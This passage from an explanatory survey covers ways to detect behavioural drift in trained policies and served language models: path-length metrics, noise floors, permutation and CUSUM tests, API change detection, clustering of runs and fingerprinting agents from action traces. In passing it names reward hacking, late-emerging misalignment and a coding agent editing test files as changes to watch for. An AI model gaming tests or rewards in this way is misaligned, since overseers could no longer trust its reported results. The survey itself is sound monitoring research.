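OMR = Σ⁺ W₁(μₖ, μₖ₊₁) / Σ W₁(μₖ, μₖ₊₁)

where Σ⁺ adds up only the steps after which the distance to μ* is smaller than before. In the fork example, ESL is 2.16/1.44 = 1.5 and OMR is 1.80/2.16 = 0.83.

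Both definitions assume that the run ends at an optimal policy. If it ends somewhere else, Nkhumise and colleagues show that ESL is too low by a fraction of at most

2 · W₁(final, optimal) / W₁(initial, final)

So if the final policy is a tenth as far from the optimal one as from the initial one, the error is at most 20%. A developer rarely knows the optimal policy, though, and can't compute either ratio until the run is over. "Optimal" also means optimal for the reward the designers wrote down, so a run that heads straight for a reward hack would have an ESL near 1 and a high OMR. For detecting drift, it is more useful to measure the distance from a checkpoint whose behaviour someone has already examined.

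### Path lengths in a small grid and in Mountain Car

Nkhumise and colleagues ran seven algorithms 40 times each in a five-by-five grid, where the agent had to get from one corner to the opposite corner. Moves always had the intended effect, and the agent got frequent feedback from the reward.

| Algorithm | ESL | OMR | Updates until convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCRL2 | 47.2 ± 8.2 | 0.49 | 61 |
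| PSRL | 23.2 ± 11.5 | 0.52 | 34 |
| Q-learning, never exploring | 15.5 ± 5.3 | 0.53 | 176 |
| DQN | 12.4 ± 7.1 | 0.54 | 226 |
| SAC | 9.26 ± 5.54 | 0.58 | 1,480 |
| Q-learning, exploring less over time | 8.10 ± 3.43 | 0.61 | 389 |
| Q-learning, always exploring | 6.27 ± 2.22 | 0.61 | 672 |

UCRL2 tries state-action pairs fairly evenly, while PSRL picks actions according to how likely they are to be the best. Both needed few updates, but these were very large. UCRL2's average step, its ESL divided by its number of updates, was about three quarters of the direct distance. For SAC, which trains neural networks in small increments, the figure is under 1%. A developer can therefore infer very little from the number of updates about how much the behaviour changed.

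ESL was higher in harder tasks. When rewards were rare, SAC's ESL rose to 27.8 and DQN's to 137. When moves sometimes had random effects, SAC's rose to 445 and DQN's to 458. Every algorithm tested under those random effects had an OMR between 0.50 and 0.52.

Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to climb out of a valley, gave the longest paths. Over five runs, SAC had an ESL of 1,619 ± 189, and DDPG, another neural-network method, 1,881 ± 500. The difference is smaller than the spread of DDPG's results, so it is weak evidence that SAC took a more direct route. Both had an OMR of 0.50. Nkhumise and colleagues also recalculated OMR from later and later starting points, and found that it stayed near one half for most of training, then rose sharply towards the end. They conclude that the early updates were purely exploratory, but sampling noise could produce similar numbers.

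### Looser clipping and longer paths

Kanervisto and colleagues used total length to test whether PPO's clipping, a standard safeguard in training, limits changes in behaviour. PPO compares the new and old probabilities of each action in its data, and its objective stops increasing once their ratio has moved more than ε from 1 in the favoured direction. A higher ε, known as the clip ratio, allows larger updates. The researchers trained five agents per setting, saved 50 checkpoints from each, ran each checkpoint for 100 episodes, and added up the 49 distances between successive policy supervectors. For comparison, they included A2C, which has no such limit.

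| Clip ratio ε | CartPole | LunarLander | BipedalWalker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 23.6 |
| 0.1 | 7.7 | 9.9 | 10.7 |
| 0.5 | 15.3 | 15.0 | 12.0 |
| 1 | 14.0 | 18.9 | 25.1 |
| 5 | 20.2 | 22.9 | 25.4 |
| 10 | 14.9 | 21.5 | 51.5 |
| A2C, no limit | 6.5 | 29.4 | 61.8 |

(The later version of the paper drops a zero from some of these numbers, so that 10.7 appears as 1.7.)

Looser clipping (a larger ε) mostly gave longer paths, though not with every increase in ε, and path lengths varied widely between runs. At ε = 10, the walker's total path length was 51.5 ± 21.1. In Acrobot, a swinging two-link arm, the total hardly changed between ε = 0.2 and ε = 10.

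The walker's path was longer at ε = 0.01 than at 0.1, although tighter clipping would be expected to shorten it. Kanervisto and colleagues use the learning curves to explain this. Policies usually change less between checkpoints as they get better at the task, but with the tightest clipping the walker struggled to improve and its step length stayed constant. Some of that step length may also be noise, since an agent that keeps falling over in different ways produces batches of episodes that differ a lot.

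The totals appear to be sums of the supervector distance instead of its square root, which gives large steps extra weight. They therefore reflect how uneven the steps were as well as how far the policy went, and looser clipping may well have made the steps more uneven.

In the same work, Kanervisto and colleagues used an expert as a fixed reference. They trained agents to imitate the expert from ten recorded episodes and measured the distance to it after each pass through the data. The distance fell as training went on. Its correlation with the agent's return averaged −0.47, with a standard deviation of 0.30 across five repetitions in each of two environments.

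### The noise floor

The noise floor is the distance between two samples from the same unchanged policy. For a histogram with K equally likely bins and n independent states per sample, one can calculate it. The share of states in one bin has a variance of about 1/(Kn), so the difference between two samples has a standard deviation of √(2/(Kn)). The average absolute value of a normal variable is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. Adding this up over K bins and taking half gives

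expected total variation ≈ √(K/(πn))

Two samples of states from the same checkpoint will differ by chance. With 10,000 states per sample, spread evenly over 1,000 bins, the expected total variation distance between them is about 0.18, so a developer who measured 0.18 between two checkpoints would have no evidence of any change. Lowering the distance expected by chance to 0.01 would take about 3.2 million states per sample.

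Real states are not independent, which raises the floor further. If ten successive states carry only as much information as one independent state, the floor in this example rises from 0.18 to about 0.52. In the fork example, policy P visits 1,000 states in 100 episodes, but only 100 decisions determine where it spends its time. Treating the states as independent gives a floor of 0.017, while the actual floor is 0.031.

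Path lengths are especially vulnerable to noise because every step adds its own. Suppose a policy moves straight from P to Q in 500 equal updates and a researcher runs 100 episodes after each update. The true ESL and OMR are both 1. Each real step is 0.003 long, but the measured steps average about 0.09, so the measured total is about 45 and the estimated ESL is about 31. The estimated OMR is about 0.52 because noise moves the estimate backwards almost as often as forwards.

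The results of Nkhumise and colleagues with random moves look rather like this. Average ESL divided by the average number of updates gives PSRL a typical step of 0.68 of the direct distance when moves were reliable and 0.73 when they were not. SAC's typical step rose from 0.006 to 0.15. Noise would hide real steps most easily in an algorithm that makes tiny updates, as SAC does. Nkhumise and colleagues attribute the longer paths to greater exploratory effort, which may be part of the explanation. But their bound on the estimation error grows in proportion to the number of updates and shrinks only with the square root of the number of episodes per policy. Running one frozen policy through the same procedure would show how much of the length is noise.

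### A permutation test for two checkpoints

The formula for the noise floor assumes equally likely bins, which real policies don't provide. A permutation test estimates the floor from the data and works with any distance:

1. Run both checkpoints for the same number of episodes and compute the distance D between the two batches.
2. Pool the episodes, deal them at random into two batches of the same size, and compute the distance again.
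3. Repeat the deal B times and count the number b of distances that are at least as large as D.
4. Report the p-value, (b + 1)/(B + 1).

If the two policies are identical, the original batches are just another random split of the episodes, so D should not be unusually large. Suppose one checkpoint picks room A in nine of ten episodes and another picks it in three of ten. The total variation between the batches is 0.54, and about 2% of random splits are at least as uneven. This is fairly good evidence of a change, even from so few episodes.

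The shuffle has to move whole episodes. Shuffling individual states would break up the long stays in each room and make the random batches too similar, which would produce false alarms. If the distance uses policy supervectors, the researcher should fit the background model to the pooled episodes before shuffling, so that every shuffle uses the same model.

### False alarms over hundreds of checkpoints

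A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm in one out of 20 comparisons when nothing has changed, so 500 comparisons would produce 25 on average. False alarms tend to come in pairs, because an unusual batch from one checkpoint affects its comparisons with both the checkpoint before it and the one after.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 500 tests, it requires a p-value of 0.0001 or less, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. A permutation test with B random permutations cannot give a p-value below 1/(B + 1), so each comparison needs at least 9,999 permutations. The stricter level also makes real changes harder to detect. An alternative is to raise an alarm only if the difference persists over several later checkpoints.

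### Silent changes in served language models

The most thorough tests of these methods check whether a company has changed the language model behind its API, the interface through which other programs send prompts to the model. Customers often have no other way to know. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

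Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the problem as a comparison of two samples. They send the same prompts to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, collect about ten completions per prompt from each, and compute the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the two sets. They measure the similarity of two completions by counting the positions where their tokens match. They get a p-value either by drawing repeated samples from the trusted copy or by using a permutation test.

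With 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it detected a real change about three times out of four. The changes were lower numerical precision, which saves money, and watermarks, which make the output traceable.

Gao and colleagues then audited 31 Llama endpoints from nine providers in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 differed from Meta's published weights. To limit false alarms, they accepted a match with either of two common levels of precision, repeated each test on ten samples, and flagged an endpoint only if at least half of the tests rejected a match. When they combined three sets of prompts, they also divided the 1% significance level by three.

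A flagged endpoint isn't necessarily worse. On coding problems, the MMD between two providers explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed. In some pairs, both models failed nearly every problem but produced very different wrong answers.

*Model Equality Testing* has had mixed results elsewhere. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), its power to detect lower precision in smaller models stayed below 20% and was usually near 5%, no better than the false-alarm rate. The study also found large distances between copies of the same model running on different software, so for agents, the noise floor should be measured from reruns on the same simulator or harness as the new checkpoint.

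*DiFR* (2025) describes the Rank-based Uniformity Test, which needs only one completion per prompt from the API when the auditor has a local copy of the model. The auditor draws about 100 completions from the local copy and ranks the API's completion among them by the local model's probabilities. If the models are the same, all ranks should be equally common.

### Monitoring hour by hour

Testing every hour can be expensive. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, reduced the cost by sending a single letter, "x", and asking for one token along with the log probabilities of the most likely alternatives. These values fluctuate even when the model hasn't changed, partly because servers process requests in batches of varying size. The method therefore averages them over several requests, takes the mean absolute difference between the averages, and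 uses a permutation test to check whether the difference is significant.

Log probability tracking reached an AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.670 for *Model Equality Testing*. AUC is the probability that a changed model scores higher than an unchanged one. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 with log probability tracking and $146 with *Model Equality Testing*. However, only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities.

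For continuous monitoring they used a change-point rule, which looks for the moment when a series of measurements shifts. At each hour, it computes the difference S between the average of the latest 24 samples and the average of the 24 before them. It raises an alarm if

S > 1.0 and S > m + 12 · σ

where m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of S over a window of 100 values. The fixed threshold filters out small shifts, and the relative one allows for endpoints that are always noisy. Over more than four months and 189 endpoints, the rule found 37 suspected changes. Of the four providers that the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two would not give details, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

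B3IT (Chauvin et al., 2026) detects model changes without log probabilities. It searches for prompts where two first tokens are almost equally likely. At the lowest sampling temperature, most prompts always produce the same first token, but these "border inputs" sometimes produce one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model tends to make one token more likely than the other. B3IT detected a single step of fine-tuning on one example with an AUC of 0.87.

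B3IT compares new samples with a fixed reference of 50 samples per prompt. To keep costs low, it takes only three new samples from each of five prompts. If a prompt has two equally likely tokens, three samples from an unchanged model will all show the same token 25% of the time. The average total variation from an even split is then 0.25, which is a high noise floor because a complete collapse to one token gives only 0.5. An unchanged model would reach 0.5 on all five prompts about once in 1,000 checks.

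The researchers monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days. Over these roughly 1,200 checks, they would expect about one such false alarm if every prompt were perfectly tied. They therefore counted a change only if the average stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four more. Eight endpoints met this condition. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, showing that the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different one.

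All these methods compare a model's actions (its outputs on a fixed list of prompts), so they don't show whether an agent built on the model now ends up in different situations.

### Changes too slow for step-by-step tests

Comparing neighbouring checkpoints works for sudden changes but can miss slow ones. Suppose policy P's probability of picking room B rises by 0.01 at every checkpoint, and the developer runs 100 episodes each time. Each step has a total variation of 0.009, well below the noise floor of 0.031. A test at the 5% level would detect any given step about 6% of the time, so the alarms would look like false ones. After 50 checkpoints, the policy would have gone from choosing B in 10% of episodes to 60%.

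Comparing each checkpoint with the first detects this drift much sooner, with about a 50% chance of detection at the tenth checkpoint and a 95% chance at the twentieth.

The change-point rule for log probabilities has the same weakness as comparing neighbouring checkpoints. Under steady drift, each 24-sample window differs from the previous one by the same amount. That amount becomes the running mean, so no value stands out from it.

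A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is better at detecting small differences that last. Chauvin and colleagues mention it in the log probability paper as something to try. If dₜ is the distance between checkpoint t and the reference, a simple version is

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + dₜ − k)

with an alarm when Cₜ exceeds a limit h. The allowance k should be somewhat above the noise floor, so that C keeps returning to zero while nothing changes. In the fork example, an unchanged P exceeds a distance of 0.075 only 5% of the time. If the measured distance settles at 0.07, no single comparison at that level raises an alarm. With k = 0.05 and h = 0.1, each checkpoint adds 0.02 to the sum, and the alarm comes at the sixth.

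If all comparisons use the same reference batch and that batch is unusual, its error affects every distance, and the CUSUM accumulates it. The reference therefore needs many more episodes than each new checkpoint. Updating the reference every few checkpoints would let slow drift go undetected again, unless someone examines the behaviour of each new reference first.

### Telling worrying drift from ordinary learning

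Any detectable change in a served model is of interest, because the model is supposed to stay the same. Training is meant to change the policy, however, and a sensitive enough test will find a difference between almost any two checkpoints. Gao and colleagues could usually detect fine-tuning after 42 training steps, even when they fine-tuned the model on code and tested it on Wikipedia text. B3IT often detects a single step. A statistically significant difference is therefore little help in judging whether a change is worrying, and the size and timing of the change matter more.

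One way to judge the size of behavioural drift is to train several runs with different random seeds and record the usual range of step lengths between checkpoints and distances from the starting policy at each stage. A new run that falls outside this range is worth examining. The method needs enough runs to estimate the range, and it can't detect a problem that all the runs share.

Kanervisto and colleagues found that the walker's steps became shorter as its return improved, with correlations between −0.47 and −0.73 for clip ratios from 0.1 to 10, so a long step is more surprising after the return has levelled off than near the start of training. In the insecure-code experiments described earlier, misalignment appeared after the models had learned most of the task, which is another reason to watch for late changes that bring little improvement. Late movement can still be harmless, since a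 policy may shift between equally good ways of doing the task.

If a developer knows which behaviour to worry about, it is better to track that behaviour directly than to rely on a distance over all states. Suppose the share of episodes in which a coding agent edits the test files rises from 1% to 10%. With 200 episodes per checkpoint, the increase is about four times its standard error. In a histogram with 1,000 bins, sampling noise could easily hide the same increase.

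## Grouping training runs by behaviour

The distances used to detect drift within one training run can also be used to compare different runs. Agents trained with the same algorithm may behave differently because of their random seeds, and agents trained with different algorithms may behave alike. A developer with hundreds of runs can't watch them all, but could group them by behaviour and watch one from each group.

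### From distances to groups

The researcher runs every checkpoint in the same environment, makes a fingerprint of each, and fills a matrix with the distance between every pair of fingerprints. A clustering algorithm then uses the matrix to group the checkpoints. Hierarchical clustering, for example, starts with each checkpoint in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups.

Suppose four runs in the fork environment end with policies that pick room A with probabilities 0.9, 0.85, 0.15 and 0.1. The total variation distance is 0.045 between the first two and between the last two, and at least 0.63 between any other pair. Hierarchical clustering therefore puts the first two runs in one group and the last two in another.

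The last step is to compare the groups with known labels, such as the algorithm, the seed and the reward. If the groups only reflect reward, the fingerprint adds little to a plot of returns. If they match no label, someone should watch a few episodes from each group. Comparing checkpoints from the same stage of training helps, because untrained policies from different runs may resemble each other more than they resemble later checkpoints of their own runs.

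### The map of 30,000 policies

Kanervisto and colleagues used policy supervectors to compare four training algorithms. PPO and A2C are reinforcement-learning methods that repeatedly update a single policy. NEAT and CMA-ES are evolutionary methods that try many variations of promising policies and build on those that score well. The researchers expected the evolutionary methods to cover a wider range of behaviour, since random changes to a policy's parameters can have many different effects.

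In each of the five control environments, they trained five PPO agents and five A2C agents, saving 500 checkpoints per run. They also ran NEAT and CMA-ES once each per environment, saving a quarter of the candidate policies in every tenth generation. This gave roughly 30,000 policies in total. Each environment had its own 64-component background model and its own map, drawn with t-SNE, which places similar items near each other on a flat plot.

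NEAT and CMA-ES spread over large areas of the maps, as expected. In harder tasks such as the two-legged walker, PPO runs formed continuous strands, which Kanervisto and colleagues call "worms", while A2C runs formed small clouds. They attribute the strands to PPO's clipping, which keeps each policy close to the one before it.

The path lengths from the clipping experiment support this for the walker, where A2C travelled more than five times as far as PPO with its usual clip ratio of 0.2. In CartPole, however, PPO travelled about twice as far as A2C.

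The spacing of the checkpoints may also have contributed to the strands. PPO gathered 2,048 steps from each of 16 simulated walkers before every round of updates, so a run of five million steps had only about 153 rounds. If the researchers saved the 500 checkpoints at equal intervals, several PPO checkpoints in a row would be copies of the same policy. A2C updated its policy every 80 steps, so it would have made about 125 updates between checkpoints.

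The wide spread of the evolutionary methods is harder to interpret. Their maps include candidates that the algorithm tried and rejected, whereas a PPO run contributes only the policy it was training. NEAT's settings for the walker also imply that one run saved up to about 4,900 policies, nearly ten times as many as one PPO run. Each evolutionary method was run only once, so the effect of the algorithm can't be separated from that of the seed.

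### What t-SNE distorts

t-SNE starts by converting distances into probabilities of being neighbours. For points i and j at distance d(i, j),

p(j | i) = exp(−d(i, j)²/(2σᵢ²)) / Σ exp(−d(i, k)²/(2σᵢ²)), over all k other than i

t-SNE chooses a separate width σᵢ for each point so that every point has roughly the same effective number of neighbours. The user sets this number, called the perplexity. t-SNE then arranges the points on the plot so that their neighbour probabilities there match the original ones as closely as possible.

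t-SNE expands dense groups and shrinks sparse ones because σᵢ adapts to how crowded a region is. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) plotted two clusters, one ten times as spread out as the other, and the two clusters appeared about the same size. So the area NEAT covers on a map is poor evidence of how varied its policies are.

Gaps between groups are unreliable too. When Wattenberg and colleagues plotted three clusters, with one pair five times as far apart as another, the clusters looked equally spaced at low perplexity. Random points with no clusters formed distinct clumps at a perplexity of 2. t-SNE also broke a continuous loop in three of five plots, so a break in a PPO strand does not necessarily mean that the behaviour changed abruptly. Reading distances between clusters from such plots is still common, according to *A Critical Analysis of the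 Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025).

*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that even a perfectly clustered plot can come from data with almost no clusters. Adding the same constant to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom of the formula above by the same factor, so the probabilities and the possible plots stay the same.

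For example, suppose the squared distance between two policies is 1 if they belong to the same group and 4 if they don't. The distances are then 1 and 2, so the groups are clearly separated. Adding 100 to each squared distance makes the distances nearly equal, at 10.05 and 10.20, but t-SNE can still produce exactly the same picture.

Independent sampling noise in the hundreds of entries of a long fingerprint adds a similar amount to every squared distance, so t-SNE may draw tidy groups even when the differences between them are small compared with this noise floor. This can help reveal real groups in noisy data, but the plot doesn't show how large the differences are.

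t-SNE also hides outliers. Bergam and colleagues plotted 5,050 users of a financial service, 50 of whom were committing fraud. The fraudulent users were far from the rest in the original data, but t-SNE mixed them in with everyone else. Principal component analysis (PCA), which projects the data onto the directions of greatest variation, kept most of them apart.

In a mixture of two 2,000-dimensional clusters with 400 points, adding a single point at the overall mean also destroyed the clusters on the plot. A supervector made from very few states stays near the background model, so it might have a similar effect.

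### Checking the groups with numbers

A quantitative check uses the original distances instead of the plot. One common measure is the silhouette score. For policy i, let a be its average distance to the other members of its group, and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. Then

S(i) = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The score ranges from −1 to 1, and the average over all policies measures how well separated the groups are. For the four runs in the fork environment, putting the first two in one group and the last two in another gives an average of 0.93. If the first and third runs used one algorithm and the second and fourth another, grouping them by algorithm would give −0.47, so the algorithm would not explain the behavioural groups.

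A permutation test can show whether a score could be due to chance. It has to shuffle the labels of whole runs, since checkpoints from one run resemble each other whatever the algorithm. There are 126 ways to split five PPO runs and five A2C runs into two groups of five, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/126, or about 0.8%. Training more runs lowers this limit, but saving more checkpoints per run doesn't.

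Another check is to find each checkpoint's nearest neighbour among the other runs and count how often the two share an algorithm. The checkpoint's own run is excluded because the nearest neighbour would otherwise usually be the checkpoint saved just before or after it.

### The cost of comparing every pair

N policies make N(N − 1)/2 pairs, which is about 450 million for 30,000 policies. Kanervisto and colleagues needed fewer pairs because they made a separate map for each environment. If the policies were split evenly, each environment would have 6,000 policies and about 18 million pairs, for a total of about 90 million pairs.

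The choice of distance determines whether 450 million comparisons are practical. If computing one Wasserstein distance took a hundredth of a second, comparing all the pairs would take 52 days. Training a classifier for every pair would take far too long.

Supervectors take much less computation to compare because they share a background model. Multiplying each entry by √(wₖ/(2vₖ)) turns the supervector distance into an ordinary squared distance between two lists of numbers. Here wₖ and vₖ are the background weight and variance. For the walker, 450 million comparisons between lists of 1,536 numbers take about two trillion arithmetic operations, which a modern processor can do in minutes. The results fit in 1.8 GB at four bytes each.

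Most of the resources then go to running the policies. All the experiments by Kanervisto and colleagues, including the maps, took about a week on two machines and used up to 300 GB of storage. For language-model agents, running 100 episodes from each of 30,000 policies would cost $300,000 even at ten cents an episode.

Fitting the background model also takes a lot of memory, so Kanervisto and colleagues fitted it to a subsample of at most 100 policies per algorithm and ten million states. Each PPO map had 2,500 checkpoints. If 1% of those checkpoints shared an unusual behaviour, a random sample of 100 would miss them all about 36% of the time, and the background model would then have no component for that behaviour. Sampling some policies from every run and every stage of training would reduce this risk for behaviours that last a while.

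Ten times as many policies make 100 times as many pairs, but most uses don't need every pair. At a perplexity of 30, fast versions of t-SNE use only about 90 neighbours per point, or 2.7 million distances for 30,000 policies. Approximate nearest-neighbour search can find most of these neighbours without comparing every pair, and it suits rescaled supervectors because they use ordinary distances.

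If the distance obeys the triangle inequality, a few reference policies can also make many comparisons unnecessary. Suppose policy X is at distance 1 from a reference policy and policy Y is at distance 5. X and Y must then be at least 4 apart, so if X already has a neighbour at distance 2, there is no need to compare X with Y.

### Recovering policies from mixed episodes

Sometimes a log contains episodes from several policies and nobody recorded which policy produced which episode. Hu, Wang and Du (2025), in *Policy-Based Trajectory Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, try to recover the policies from the episodes themselves. Their first method, PG-Kmeans, works as follows:

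1. Assign the episodes to K groups at random.
2. For each group, train a policy to imitate the actions in its episodes.
3. Move each episode to the group whose policy gives the highest probability to its actions, Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no episode moves.

Every round improves the total fit, and there are only finitely many ways to assign the episodes, so the procedure must stop. It took at most 20 rounds in the experiments. PG-Kmeans compares each episode with K policies instead of with every other episode, so it doesn't need a distance matrix.

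The second method, CAAE, trains one network to turn each episode into a short vector and another to predict the agent's actions from that vector and the current observation. A penalty pulls each vector towards the nearest of K learned centres, which define the groups.

Hu and colleagues scored the groups by normalised mutual information (NMI), which is 1 if the groups match the true policies exactly and 0 if they are unrelated. They compared both methods with several others, including one that groups episodes only by return.

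| Dataset | PG-Kmeans | CAAE | Return only |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Hopper | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Walker2d | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| Ant | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.05 |
| Takeball | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Diagonal | 0.92 | 0.87 | – |
| Extra | 0.02 | 0.43 | – |
| Pathfollowing | 0.12 | 0.15 | – |

The first four datasets come from simulated robots, and each mixes episodes from a mediocre policy and an expert one. In two of them, return alone nearly separates the two policies' episodes, so the results for the other two, Walker2d and Ant, are more impressive. PG-Kmeans depends on its random starting groups. Single runs on Hopper averaged only 0.26. The score of 0.99 comes from repeating the procedure and keeping the run with the best fit, which can be identified without labels.

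Both methods did badly where the policies differ in only a few steps. In Pathfollowing, the three policies conflict only near the start, so one network can imitate them all fairly well. In Extra, one policy always visits two special squares and another never does. Counting visits to those squares would separate the two immediately, but you would have to know which squares to count.

The fork environment shows another limit. If half the episodes come from P and half from Q, PG-Kmeans would probably group them by room and infer two policies that never existed, one that always picks A and one that always picks B. A tenth of the episodes would be in the wrong group, giving an NMI of 0.53. No method could do better from single episodes, because an episode in room A looks the same whichever policy produced it. Hu and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming deterministic policies.

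Even when policies are deterministic, there can be more than one correct way to group their episodes. In an earlier version of Takeball, four numbered balls were shuffled among four positions, and each policy always fetched the ball with its own number. PG-Kmeans almost always grouped the episodes by the position of the fetched ball. Four policies that each go to a fixed position would produce the same mix of episodes, and they are easier for a network to learn. The method found the true policies only when its starting groups were close to them, with an NMI above 0.6.

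### Maps of language models

The largest behavioural maps of language models compare the probabilities the models assign to fixed texts. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) gave 1,018 models the same 10,000 texts and recorded the logarithm of the probability that each model assigned to each text. Each model's fingerprint is thus a list of 10,000 numbers. If ℓᵢ(x) is the entry of model i for text x, then

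KL(i, j) ≈ ½ · variance of [ℓᵢ(x) − ℓⱼ(x)] over the texts x

For example, if the difference is +2 nats on half the texts and −2 on the other half, the variance is 4 and the KL divergence is about 2 nats per text. The approximation assumes that both models are close to the distribution the texts came from.

On a t-SNE map of these fingerprints, models of the same family, such as Llama 2 or Gemma, tended to cluster, and so did models built for programming. Computing one fingerprint for a model with seven billion parameters took about ten minutes on a single graphics processor, so a thousand such models would take about a week. Comparing the roughly 518,000 pairs of fingerprints takes far less time.

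*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to training checkpoints. It uses Pythia, a family of models with published checkpoints from throughout training, and covers five model sizes and seven seeds of the smallest. Its measurements, which also include other models, give a scale for judging distances without a plot.

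| Comparison | Median KL divergence (bits per byte) |
|---|---|
| Checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, late in training | 0.011 |
| Checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, early in training | 0.067 |
| Different seeds, end of training | 0.12 |
| Before and after fine-tuning | 0.40 |
| Different model sizes | 0.48 |
| Random pair from the same family | 0.95 |
| Random pair from all models | 2.2 |

Runs that differ only in their seed are thus much closer together than random models from one family. But the distances in the last two rows vary widely between pairs, so a single distance can't show whether two models belong to the same family.

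Kishino and colleagues also used the distances to identify two faulty runs among the nine seeds of the smallest of the five models. They left these runs out after the KL divergence revealed spikes in their training loss. Some training paths also had jumps in the two-dimensional t-SNE plot, but these came from squeezing the paths into two dimensions, and a three-dimensional plot reduced them.

Late in training, the weights kept drifting while the text probabilities barely changed. Doubling the number of steps between two checkpoints roughly doubled the squared distance between their weights, but raised the KL divergence between their text probabilities by only about 15%. Grouping checkpoints by their weights would therefore have exaggerated the differences in their behaviour.

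These maps compare text probabilities rather than visited states, so they have the same strengths and weaknesses as an action distance over a fixed list of situations. They have no sampling noise from running the model, but they can't show where a model would end up if it acted on its own outputs. The choice of texts also matters. Kishino and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between distances from two random samples of one collection, but they did not test texts from other domains.

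Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*, mapped 552 models by the probability each gives a fixed response to a given prompt, which is closer to how people use the models. Repeating the prompt, or adding a request to think step by step, moved the models in consistent directions on the map, and the effect of making both changes was roughly the sum of their separate effects. The same weights can therefore have different positions on the map under different prompts, so a map of language-model agents should treat each combination of model and harness as a separate policy.

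## Recognising language-model agents from their action traces

An agent built on a language model leaves a record of its actions, including the files it opened, the commands it ran, and what it did when something failed. Researchers have used such records to identify the model behind an agent, and a few have tried to measure how a single agent changes. Both tasks need something that can serve as a state.

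### What can stand in for a state

The full transcript makes a poor state because it almost never repeats. The usual substitutes are coarser, and each hides something.

| Stand-in for the state | Example | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Category of a tool call | "Edit" | Which file the agent edited, and when |
| Transition between categories | "Edit, then test" | Links between actions that are further apart |
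| Repository state | The tests pass and the test files are unchanged | Reading, checking, and any change the agent later undid |
| Text embedding | A vector for each message | Whether a difference comes from wording or behaviour |

A tool's name isn't always enough to categorise a call to it. A shell command, for example, may read a file, change it or run the tests. In *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) therefore also use the call's arguments and results.

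Categories can also come from the data. *Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) starts with single actions and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new symbol, so a common routine such as "read, edit, test" can become one symbol. Oderinwale stopped at 192 symbols, where groups of traces best matched the agents that produced them. A vocabulary chosen this way is sensible for telling agents apart, but it may be less good at showing a change within one agent.

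The repository state (the contents of the project's files) is the best record of what an agent did to the outside world. Unlike a count of edits, it shows whether the agent altered the tests. But two agents rarely write the same code, so researchers reduce the repository to a few yes-or-no checks.

Text embeddings can handle any kind of message, but they depend on how the model writes. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes monitoring agents by comparing their written reasoning with a stored baseline. According to the paper, a new model version may shift the embeddings so much that the old baseline becomes meaningless, so the developer must suspend the agent and build a new baseline. This prevents false alarms, but it also gives up the comparison between the old and new versions that would reveal drift.

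### Why the order of actions matters

One coding agent might read a file, edit it, run the tests and submit, while another reads the file, runs the tests, edits it and submits. Both have the same action counts, although only the first tested its change. Counting transitions between actions distinguishes them, because only the first goes from "edit" to "test".

Transitions can fail too. If both agents reread the file after every edit and every test, their traces are

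- read, edit, read, test, read, submit
- read, test, read, edit, read, submit

Each trace contains the same five transitions, so to tell these agents apart, a fingerprint needs a feature that covers a longer span of the trace, such as whether the agent ran a test after its last edit.

Zhao, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *AgentTrace*, measured how much the order of actions helps. They asked agents to copy awkward strings into a tool's input. Models split text into tokens in different ways, so some of them garble the string and the tool rejects it. The agent then tries to repair its call. The method scores each candidate model M by the probability it gives to the first outcome E and the repairs r₁, r₂, … that follow:

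P(trace | M) = P(E | M) · P(r₁ | E, M) · P(r₂ | r₁, E, M) · …

With 50 strings per test, this method correctly identified which of six models was being tested 96.0% of the time. Accuracy was 77.0% when the repairs were counted without regard to their order. The first outcome alone could not distinguish the small and large versions of Llama 3, which split text identically, but using the repairs as well identified them correctly 93% of the time. The smaller version tended to get stuck repeating the same kind of fix.

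All six models ran in the same harness, and all are now old (the target was GPT-4o). The strings were also designed to cause errors, so the result may not hold in ordinary work, where agents make fewer errors.

### How LIDAR works

Wang and colleagues built LIDAR (LLM Identification from Decisions and Actions at Runtime) to check whether a remote service is running the model it advertises. The customer controls the harness and the files but cannot see the service's internals. The method has five steps.

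**1. Set the tasks.** There are three small coding tasks, each in two versions.

| Probe pair | Task | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERIFY | Fix a function that mishandles strings made only of spaces | No instruction to run a check | The prompt tells the agent to run the tests and report the result |
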